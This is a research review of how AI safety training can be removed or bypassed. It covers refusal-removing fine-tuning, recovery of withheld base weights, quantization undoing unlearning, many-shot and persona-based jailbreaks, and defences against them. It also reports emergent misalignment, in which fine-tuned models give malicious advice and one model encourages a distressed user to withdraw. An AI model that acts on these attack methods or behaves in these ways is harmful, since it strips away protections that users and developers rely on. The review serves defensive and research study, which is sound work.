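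If training on harmful examples only returned a model to its base version, the model should not end up more harmful than the base. In the 2024 study of shallow safety training, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 instructions. After training on 100 harmful examples, the chat version gave harmful answers to 80.0% of the same instructions. The 11-point gap is weak evidence because the two tests used different standing instructions, but it suggests that harmful examples teach a model to comply as well as making it forget to refuse.

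Research on the internals of models also suggests that refusal can be removed separately from other behavior. Stokel-Walker describes a 2024 paper in which Andrew Arditi and others found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. Without that part, models refused much less often. Training a model to avoid toxic language, by contrast, made slight changes across all its neurons. Removing a model's refusals may be much easier than removing the harmful knowledge that those refusals keep it from sharing.

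Fine-tuning on harmless data may work differently. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, randomly chosen harmless examples left Qwen closer to its pretrained version but did not have this effect on Llama. Some accidental damage therefore looks like a partial return to the pretrained model, at least in some models, while deliberate removal looks more like the selective loss of one behaviour. A model that has lost only its refusals does not meet the strict definition of a downgrade. Whether it meets the looser one is unclear, because Qi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues compared their altered models mainly with the finished versions, not the base models.

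The difference affects how a developer should test a model before release. Testing the base model would show the worst attackers could do if they could only bring back that model. If they can keep the assistant and remove its refusals, that test will understate the danger, and the developer should instead test a fully trained assistant that never refuses, like the one OpenAI built from gpt-oss.

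## Restoring earlier weights

A fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals is usually a new model, not an old one. Bringing back the old one means getting back its weights. Let θ₀ be the weights of an earlier version. Exact restoration starts from one or more later models and arrives at weights θ* that are almost identical to θ₀:

‖θ* − θ₀‖ < ε,

where ε is a very small number. Approximate restoration only requires the new model to behave like the earlier one. Its weights may be quite different, because many combinations of billions of numbers produce nearly the same text. Someone who kept a copy of the earlier version does not need to restore anything and can simply load the file.

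Of these, only exact restoration is strictly a rollback. It brings back the earlier model's response to every input, including untested ones. A model that merely behaves like the earlier one may differ from it on inputs where nobody has compared the two. Earlier behaviour can partly return without the earlier weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited the weights of several models to remove their refusals, and further training brought some of the refusals back without reversing the edit.

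### Recovering a hidden original

Some developers publish an assistant but keep its base model private. Microsoft did this with Phi-4, and *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives safety concerns as the reason. Withholding a base model protects it only if nobody can reconstruct it from the published versions.

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that the weights a model had before fine-tuning can sometimes be recovered. The paper studied low-rank fine-tuning in which the developer adds a small correction to the original weights and publishes only the sum. When several published models came from the same original, the paper's method could recover the original weights very closely.

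| Model | Fine-tuned versions used | Error of a fine-tuned version | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on example responses | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on preferences | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

Each error is the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference from the original weights, averaged over the model's layers. In the last row, the typical difference per weight fell from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻¹¹, so the recovered weights were roughly a million times closer to the original than the fine-tuned ones.

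The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale of visual difference, images from the fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion scored 0.514 against the original model's images, while images from the recovered model scored 0.009. The recovered Mistral model gave answers very similar to the original's. The method needed no training data and took less than five minutes for Mistral on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

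These experiments did not expose any secret model, because Horwitz and colleagues used public originals so that they could measure the error. The method works only if an attacker has the weights of several models that share one original, and the developer made all of them by low-rank fine-tuning. Horwitz and colleagues did not attempt recovery after full fine-tuning, which they thought was probably the hardest case. Developers were publishing model families with several versions, and low-rank fine-tuning was becoming more common, but Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had used it to align several versions of one base model.

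Public sites host many low-rank variants of well-known assistants, but these do not put a hidden base model at risk. Their makers started from the published assistants, so recovering the starting weights would just return those assistants. Only variants made by someone who holds the hidden model could expose it.

A developer that wants to keep a base model private should avoid publishing several low-rank versions of it, and should assess each new version together with those already released. Horwitz and colleagues expected later methods to need fewer versions, so a set of versions that is safe at release may become unsafe when it is too late to withdraw them.

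In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against the recovery method. *LoREnc* (2026) proposed an encryption scheme for models and their low-rank corrections, and tested it against the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The recovered weights stayed far from the original even when the attacker had many fine-tuned versions. Two simpler ways of choosing the encryption key failed. The scheme added less than half a percent to the model's size and computation, but it cannot protect a model that its developer has already published unencrypted.

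### An assistant that imitates a base model

In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Jack Morris published an altered copy of the smaller version called gpt-oss-20b-base. Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, had trained the assistant further on general text until it went back to continuing the text it was given. He did this with a low-rank correction of about 60 million numbers, equal to 0.3% of the model's 21 billion weights, according to the model's description page.

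Morris wrote, "We basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training" (VentureBeat, 2025). The altered model produced freer text and gave instructions that OpenAI's version would refuse. It also reproduced, word for word, three of the six book excerpts Morris tried. After criticism, Morris explained that he claimed to have recovered, "with some error", the base model's distribution (the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens), not its weights.

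Even this narrower claim was hard to check, because OpenAI had released only the finished assistant, so outsiders had no base model to compare with the copy. The copy also kept clear traces of the training that had turned the base model into an assistant. It sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot when given text laid out like a conversation with an assistant. It could also still work through reasoning tasks in gpt-oss's original conversation format, though less well than before.

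These traces suggest that Morris's extra training removed much of the model's expectation that every prompt is part of a conversation with the assistant, but left its knowledge of how the assistant behaves. Assistant training had taught it both. The resulting model imitates a base model, but the extra training did not recover one.

The small size of the correction is weak evidence that the model went back to an earlier state. Morris reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still there, a small change would be enough to bring the old behaviour back. But people also use small low-rank corrections to teach models new tasks, so a small change can also produce new behaviour. A better test would be to apply the same method to an assistant whose base model is public, then compare the result with that base model. Morris planned to extend the work to Qwen assistants, which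 would allow this comparison for versions with published base models.

Restoration also cannot bring back knowledge that the base model never had. For example, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for *gpt-oss*, according to the model card.

### Knowledge that returns after compression

A model can also move back towards an earlier version by accident. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or the text of a copyrighted book. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that ordinary compression could bring much of that knowledge back.

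Researchers trained models to forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits each. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The table shows how well several models could continue passages from the novels word for word, on a scale from 0 to 100.

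| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent, kept close to the original's other predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent, with training on related text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Unlearned by negative preference training, kept close to the original's other predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

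Gradient ascent trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference training treats that text as an example of a bad answer. Before compression, the unlearned models did no better than the model that had never trained on the novels. Compression did not help that model, so the returning text must have come from knowledge that the unlearned models had retained. Two 4-bit compression methods that were more sophisticated gave similar results on the news articles.

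The explanation is rounding. With N bits, compression replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the step Δ is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. A change from 0.412 to 0.418 therefore disappears at 4 bits, where both values round to 0.4, but remains at 8 bits, where they round to 0.4125 and 0.41875. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of 0.006 survives 4-bit compression only about 6% of the time.

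Unlearning methods make small changes to a model's weights to avoid damaging its other abilities. Compressing the unlearned model therefore produces nearly the same weights as compressing the original. This is much closer to a true rollback than Morris's project, although the result is a degraded copy of the original. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with no attempt to protect other abilities, did survive compression, but only because it had destroyed the model's usefulness.

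Zhang and colleagues tried making larger changes to selected parts of the model. With the first gradient-ascent method in the table, this cut the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the compressed model's score on related material it was meant to retain, from 51.3 to 35.5. With the other gradient-ascent method, the uncompressed model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The results depended heavily on the training settings.

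Later researchers have confirmed the problem and found better remedies. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same account of rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the unlearning in a low-rank correction, which makes the changes large enough to survive rounding. In one test with the novels, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 for usefulness with this method, compared with 50.2 with full fine-tuning, and still reproduced almost none of the text. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weights that can shift slightly in any direction without bringing the knowledge back.

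Two other unlearning methods have held up under 4-bit compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that compression raised its unlearned model's score on questions about the news articles by 9 points, to 28.8, still below the 35.4 scored by a compressed model trained without the articles. *KUDA* (2026) tested hazardous knowledge, news and books and found no consistent recovery of the unlearned material, though compression made the model somewhat less useful.

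So compression undoes light unlearning, but not every kind of unlearning. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it also weakens refusals, and their result for novels may not apply to them, because safety training can change the weights by different amounts. Anyone who releases an unlearned model should test the compressed versions too, since many people will run those instead of the original.

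### Putting safe weights back

A provider can also repair a model by restoring earlier weights. If fine-tuning has made a customer's model less safe, the provider could restore all the original weights, but the customer would lose everything the model learned from fine-tuning. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes restoring only some of the weights.

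The method runs harmful requests through the safe original model and the fine-tuned model and compares their internal activity. It finds the weights that would most reduce the difference if restored to their original values, restores a small share of them, and repeats the process. Where possible, it also checks the model's performance on the customer's task and stops if that drops by more than 5%.

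Yang and colleagues tested it on 125 fine-tuned models. They took five open models with 2 to 13 billion weights, trained each on five tasks, such as summarising conversations and writing database queries, and mixed in varying numbers of harmful examples. On average, the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 33.25% of 700 harmful questions. The repair cut that rate to 1.74% and lowered task performance by an average of 2.9%. The drop in performance was below 1% in 30 cases and above 4.5% in 15. The rule for stopping helps explain why the drops were small.

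Restoring selected weights also reduced task performance less than broader repairs did. In a Llama 2 model trained to detect AI-written text, directly correcting the model's internal activity as it ran cut harmful answers from 56.4% to 20.1%, but lowered task performance from 94.3 to 86.6, compared with 90.3 when weights were restored. Although each restored weight is an exact copy, the repaired model mixes restored and unrestored weights in a combination that never existed before, so it restores safe behaviour only approximately.

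The method requires the safe original, which a provider normally has. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower problem, in which the defender has only the altered model and someone has changed a single fact in its weights, such as the name of Germany's chancellor, perhaps to spread misinformation. At best, their method restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, an old model, about 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen 2.5. It removed the false answer more often than it recovered the true one. At the setting that restored about 80% of the original answers in Llama 3, the false answer survived in only about 6% of cases.

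Repairs made after fine-tuning suit hosted services because the provider can apply them without changing how customers train. Yang and colleagues' method also worked when a customer had trained only on harmful examples. It cut the rate of harmful answers from 41.8% to 0.92% on one test set and from 69.3% to 1.3% on another. *SLDR* (2026) describes several other repairs, including methods that prune weights linked to harmful behaviour.

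An attacker who knows about a repair may be able to plan around it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a different weight repair, which restored refusals in four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair became less effective when the researchers made ordinary changes to the fine-tuning, and it failed against an attack designed to defeat it. A detector meant to catch such failures missed most of them on that model. With open weights, the attacker does not need to defeat the repair, because only whoever holds the altered copy can decide whether to apply it.

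## Many-shot prompting

If a prompt lists a dozen English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, a language model will usually supply the French without being told to translate. Researchers call this in-context learning, and each example a "shot". The ability comes from pretraining. Ordinary text is full of lists, tables and transcripts, and a model has to pick up their patterns and continue them to predict such text well. People rely on this every day, for instance when they show a model three reports in the house style and ask for a fourth.

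Many-shot prompting places many example exchanges in one prompt. In an attack, the examples show an assistant complying with requests the real model would refuse.

### The study of 2024

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains that the attack became practical as context windows grew. At the start of 2023, a context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take in a million or more. Anthropic told other developers about the weakness before publishing the paper.

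*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues behind that announcement, tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion weights) and Mistral 7B with up to 256 examples. On requests for violent, deceptive or otherwise prohibited content, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all the models tested. The basic version of the attack needed API access, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps did not let users insert invented past exchanges.

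Anil and colleagues found that the effect grows in a regular way:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

- P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples. E means an average over many requests.
- The minus sign makes the left side a measure of resistance. It is large when the harmful reply is improbable and falls towards zero as the reply becomes certain.
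- C sets the starting height of the curve, before the examples have had much effect.
- α is the rate at which resistance falls as examples accumulate. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line and α is its slope.
- K is a floor that resistance never drops below, however long the prompt. If K were 3, the typical probability of the harmful reply could not rise above e^(−3), or about 5%.

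This relation is called a power law. The same form described how models improved on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, as the number of examples grew. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples to learn. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers might struggle to block the attack without damaging that ability.

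### Starting point and slope

The formula helps a developer distinguish between lowering the initial chance of a harmful reply and reducing the effect of each further example. Anil and colleagues tracked C and α during ordinary safety training, both on example responses and on preferences. C rose, so a harmful reply became less likely at the outset. But α stayed about the same, so each further example weakened the model's resistance as before. Training against the attack, using harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, had the same result. K did not change noticeably either.

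The numbers below are invented to illustrate the difference, and their units are arbitrary. K is zero, and the model complies when its resistance falls to 1.

| Examples in the prompt | Original model (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Higher start (C = 16, α = 0.5) | Flatter slope (C = 8, α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | **1** | 2 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 0.5 | **1** | 2 |
| 4,096 | 0.13 | 0.25 | **1** |

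Doubling the starting height looks impressive in a test with a single example but delays failure only from 64 examples to 256. Halving the slope doesn't change that test's result, but it delays failure to 4,096 examples. With a slope of zero, the model would never fail. A developer who tests only short prompts will therefore miss the more valuable improvement.

A higher starting point can still be enough if the context window can't hold the number of examples the attack needs. But context windows have kept growing, so a margin that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

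### Changing the prompt

Anil and colleagues had more success with changing the prompt before it reached the model. For requests involving deception, with 205 examples in the prompt, adding warning text before and after the user's prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting demonstrations of refusal at the beginning cut it only to 54%. Anthropic described its broader approach as classifying and modifying prompts, and said it had put some mitigations in place on its own systems. The 2% figure comes from one category of request on one old model, and the paper left the study of drawbacks for ordinary users to later work.

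A later defence also adds text to the prompt, placing one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*). The table gives the attack's success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Model | No defence | Better of two safety fine-tuning methods | One refusal added |
|---|---|---|---|
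| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | not tested | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | not tested | 4.2% |

The effect depended heavily on where the refusal was placed. In Llama, the success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with the same refusal in the middle. This may explain why the demonstrations at the beginning helped so little in the 2024 study. Adding the refusal barely affected the model's usefulness, whereas the better fine-tuning method raised Llama's rate of refusing harmless requests on one test from 9% to 28%.

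These rates are more reliable for comparing defences than for estimating the rate at any particular prompt length. The paper reports that the table's figures come from prompts with 32 examples, but elsewhere it gives Qwen's rate as 22.0% at 32 examples and 39.5% at 256. The tests also used only existing attacks, none of them designed against this defence.

### Training that flattens the slope

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta said that its mitigation effectively neutralised attacks of up to 256 examples. That doesn't seem to hold for every model in the family, since Chen and colleagues later broke Llama-3.1-8B with far fewer examples.

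In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) worked on the same small model and reported a flatter slope, which the 2024 study had not achieved. Panickssery co-wrote both papers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained a long run of bad examples followed by a proper reply, and others were ordinary chats or number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples. They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the provider strips out the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker then has to imitate the markers, and the training data included such imitations.

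After fine-tuning, adding more examples no longer lowered the model's resistance on three of the four test sets. At the longest prompts tested, AI judges rated between 4% and 79% of the original model's replies as appropriate, depending on the test set, compared with at least 96% of the fine-tuned model's replies on all four. With sanitisation alone, the figure was 99% or more on three sets but only about 37% on the fourth, where the examples showed an assistant insulting the user.

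The model kept its ability to learn a new task from examples, and it refused harmless requests less often than before. This suggests that a developer can suppress harmful uses of in-context learning while preserving useful ones. In long, friendly conversations, however, the judges preferred the style of the original model's replies.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the imitation markers in their training data. They also suspect that sanitisation worked so well partly because a small model has trouble recognising unfamiliar markers, so it might work less well on larger models. Their prompts stopped at 8,192 tokens, a small fraction of what newer models accept. They projected that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 examples on the test set where some slope remained.

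Longer reasoning before an answer may also help. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on arithmetic problems with many-shot prompts meant to produce a particular wrong answer. The attack worked less often as the models used more computation for reasoning, though neither was trained against it. Results were mixed for realistic misuse requests, where it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules.

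### Current models

Nobody appears to have published a many-shot measurement for the current flagship models. The most recent figures come from Chen and colleagues, whose newest test models, two versions of Gemini 2.5, date from 2025. With 256 examples, the attack succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against the older DeepSeek-V3. Those rates are far below the small Llama model's, but they were still rising with the number of examples.

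Broader tests from August 2026 show large differences between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *aiXamine* (2026) scored Claude 4.5 at 98 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, GPT-5 at 90 and Gemini 3 at 70. It used three kinds of attack, none of which was many-shot prompting. A model that does well on these tests probably has better defences against long prompts too, but neither test measures the slope of its many-shot curve.

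### Continuing a text or judging an exchange

One explanation of the attack is that a long prompt brings back the base model's tendency to continue text. Safety training taught the model to refuse in fairly short conversations. After hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant complies, the most natural continuation is another one, so the model complies instead of refusing.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a different account. They treat the model as if it were estimating what kind of exchange it is in, or which character it should enact, and each example as evidence. "Belief" here means only a probability that describes the model's output. If N is the number of examples,

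log odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + γ · N^(1−α).

The term b is the starting estimate, which is strongly negative for behaviour that training has made rare. The term γ is the strength of each example as evidence. This α, which is not the one in the power law, makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the behaviour is about 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Most of the change happens within a fairly narrow range of example counts, so a model can look safe in a test that stops just short of that range.

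Bigelow and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using yes-or-no questions about five undesirable or unusual sets of attitudes. The formula's predictions correlated with the models' actual probabilities at 0.98 on data held back from the fitting. The researchers also pushed the models' internal activity directly towards or away from a trait. This moved the whole curve, as if it had changed b, and the formula predicted how many examples would then make the trait the more likely answer. The account has not been tested on large models or on open-ended harmful requests, and it assumes that there are only two possibilities.

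It does explain the finding about starting point and slope. If safety training lowers b from −6 to −8 and leaves γ unchanged, the tipping point in the example moves from 36 to 64 examples but does not disappear. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found this pattern when they compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The assistant started with a lower probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples both versions reached the same probability. Wolf and colleagues' bound on rare behaviour uses similar reasoning.

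Chen and colleagues propose a third account, in which the examples act like a temporary fine-tuning on harmful data. As they added examples, the internal activity for one fixed harmful request drifted gradually from the region typical of harmful requests to that typical of harmless ones. This drift is consistent with their account, but it would also occur if the model were revising its estimate of what kind of exchange it was in. They show mathematically that the effect of a prompt can be written as a small change to the weights, but not that the prompt has the effects of real fine-tuning. The account also doesn't explain their own defence very well, which places a refusal after the request. In models of this type, later text cannot alter the activity at earlier text, so the refusal must affect the start of the reply, not the request itself.

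*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits poorly with all three accounts. In Llama and Qwen models given prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, the length of the prompt mattered more than the content of the examples. Harmless examples weakened the Llama models' refusals at least as much as harmful ones did, yet harmless answers should not be evidence for a harmful character or work like training on harmful data. Safety training may hold less well at lengths it rarely covered. However, the main experiments began with a hostile instruction, and the models mostly resisted when given a safe one. The length of the prompt may therefore have weakened their resistance to the hostile instruction without teaching them anything.

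### Whether this is a downgrade

Curve-fitting is unlikely to show which of these accounts is right. Arora and colleagues found that formulas that don't involve belief fitted data from seven models about as well as their own belief-based ones, and they do not claim to have proved that models reason this way.

A better test would look at behaviour that the examples do not demonstrate. Researchers could give a model hundreds of examples of one kind of misconduct, then ask about something unrelated. If the prompt had brought back the base model, other base-model traits should return too, and the new failures should overlap with the base model's. If the prompt had changed only the model's estimate of what kind of exchange it was in, the model should remain a fluent assistant that misbehaves in the way shown. Researchers would also need a neutral control prompt of equal length to separate the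 effect of the examples from that of length.

Some evidence suggests that many-shot prompting does more than return a model to an earlier policy. Bigelow and colleagues also gave a model examples in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences had been swapped. It learned the new labels along a similar curve, although no earlier version would have used them by default, so examples can evidently produce new behaviour as well as old. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, the base model itself became more likely to behave badly as the examples accumulated. An assistant that has read hundreds of examples may therefore resemble a base model that has read the same ones, which behaves worse than the base model ordinarily does.

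"Downgrade" therefore fits many-shot prompting poorly, and "jailbreak" is more accurate for now. The ability to pick up a pattern survives from pretraining, but the attacker supplies the pattern. The belief account could loosely meet the definition if the unsafe character counts as a policy that exists alongside the intended one, but nobody can list such policies or test them separately, the way they can with old snapshots.

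## Shifts of persona

The belief account of many-shot prompting assumes that a model has several characters available and that a prompt can change which one it enacts. The character a model enacts, with its typical traits and conduct, is the model's persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a broader hypothesis that extends the idea of several available characters to training. It holds that a model learns in pretraining to imitate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, because to predict well what someone will say next, it needs some representation of what they know and want. It also holds that later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and makes it the default.

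The three researchers, writing for Anthropic, offer this as a useful way to think about AI assistants and are unsure how complete it is. They also credit others with the idea, including Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. In symbols,

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(y | x, c),

where the sum runs over characters c. P(c | x) is the weight that the model gives to a character after prompt x, and P(y | x, c) is the chance that this character would reply y. A base model spreads its weight over many characters, depending on the text. Assistant training moves most of the weight to one.

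According to the hypothesis, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would reply that way. For example, a model trained to keep its instructions secret by pretending not to know them should become more willing to lie about other things. Training it to say that it can't reveal them should not have this effect.

Critics of the hypothesis doubt that the Assistant explains everything an AI assistant does. On one view, which a popular cartoon depicts as a monster wearing a friendly mask, the model has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. On the opposite view, the model is a neutral simulator and any aims belong to the character. Marks and colleagues do not choose between these views but report two findings against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which later training only selects a character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message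 about a coin toss that would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. Although it was writing as the user, not the Assistant, it made the coin land on the side for the harmless task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Its base model typically had no preference. Researchers have also found a few internal features that exist only after later training, some of them related to refusal.

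### Traits as directions

At each step, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, so researchers can look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait. Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are directions of this kind. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and collects two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The vector is

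v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it.

While the model writes, researchers can add a multiple of v to its activity to strengthen the trait, or subtract one to weaken it. They can also monitor how far the activity points along v without intervening.

The 2025 work covered traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, standing instructions and examples in a prompt all moved the model along the same vectors. This is some evidence that prompting and fine-tuning can change a model's character through the same internal representations.

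### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits in *The Assistant Axis*. They told three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, and asked each role the same 240 questions. They averaged the models' internal activity for each role. The assistant axis is the average for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles. It lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most, with consultants and reviewers near the Assistant's end and ghosts and bards far from it.

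The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on the finished model's replies and found nearly the same main directions. They also pushed two base models towards the Assistant's end of the axis and had them complete sentences about their job. The models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and mentioned a religious purpose less often. The first test shows only that the base model distinguishes between these characters when it reads them, but the second suggests that base models can also produce something like the Assistant.

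Lu and colleagues tested how conversation moves a model along the axis by having other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant's end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10). So the model's position depended mostly on the latest message, and a long conversation moved it largely because the user's messages changed.

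Lu and colleagues gave the models 2,750 openings that had them play a role, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Models further from the Assistant after the opening were more likely to give harmful replies, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Models that stayed near the Assistant very rarely gave harmful replies. The character also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies.

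Some prompts deliberately shift a model's persona by assigning it a character that would help with harm. On a published set of such prompts, three models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the harmful question. The effect could wear off. In one conversation, Qwen played a corrupt information broker and gave unethical advice, but ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the Assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials.

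Lu and colleagues limited the drift with activation capping, which replaces the activity h in a layer with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. At position 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. At position 7, it changes nothing.

In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to the character-based prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But more than a quarter of those prompts would still have worked, and the researchers chose the capping settings using the same tests, which probably makes the result look better than it is. None of the tests measured fiction or role-play, where capping seems most likely to reduce performance. Capping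 also helped in several longer conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress hinted at suicide, and the uncapped Llama encouraged the user to withdraw from the world. The capped version recognised the distress and suggested contacting other people.

These were mid-sized models from before late 2025, without step-by-step reasoning, and the users were simulated. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models by their replies and found that some drifted substantially in long coding sessions, where Lu and colleagues had seen little movement. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, and a single reminder largely restored the intended manner. The axis is probably not the only direction that matters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis as a measuring scale but does not treat it as the unique direction of the Assistant.

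### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can shift a model's character in every later conversation. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This differs from the removal of refusals because the model produces harmful content that nobody asked for.

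*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain the misalignment.

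Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned after training on any of these sets, but not after training on the matching sets of correct answers. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked about making money quickly. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers had a similar effect, and references to taking on a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

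In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the code experiment on four models. The table gives an AI judge's average alignment scores, where 100 is best.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

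The GPT results are more convincing. Both Qwen models became much less coherent even after training on secure code, so some of their decline may be general damage.

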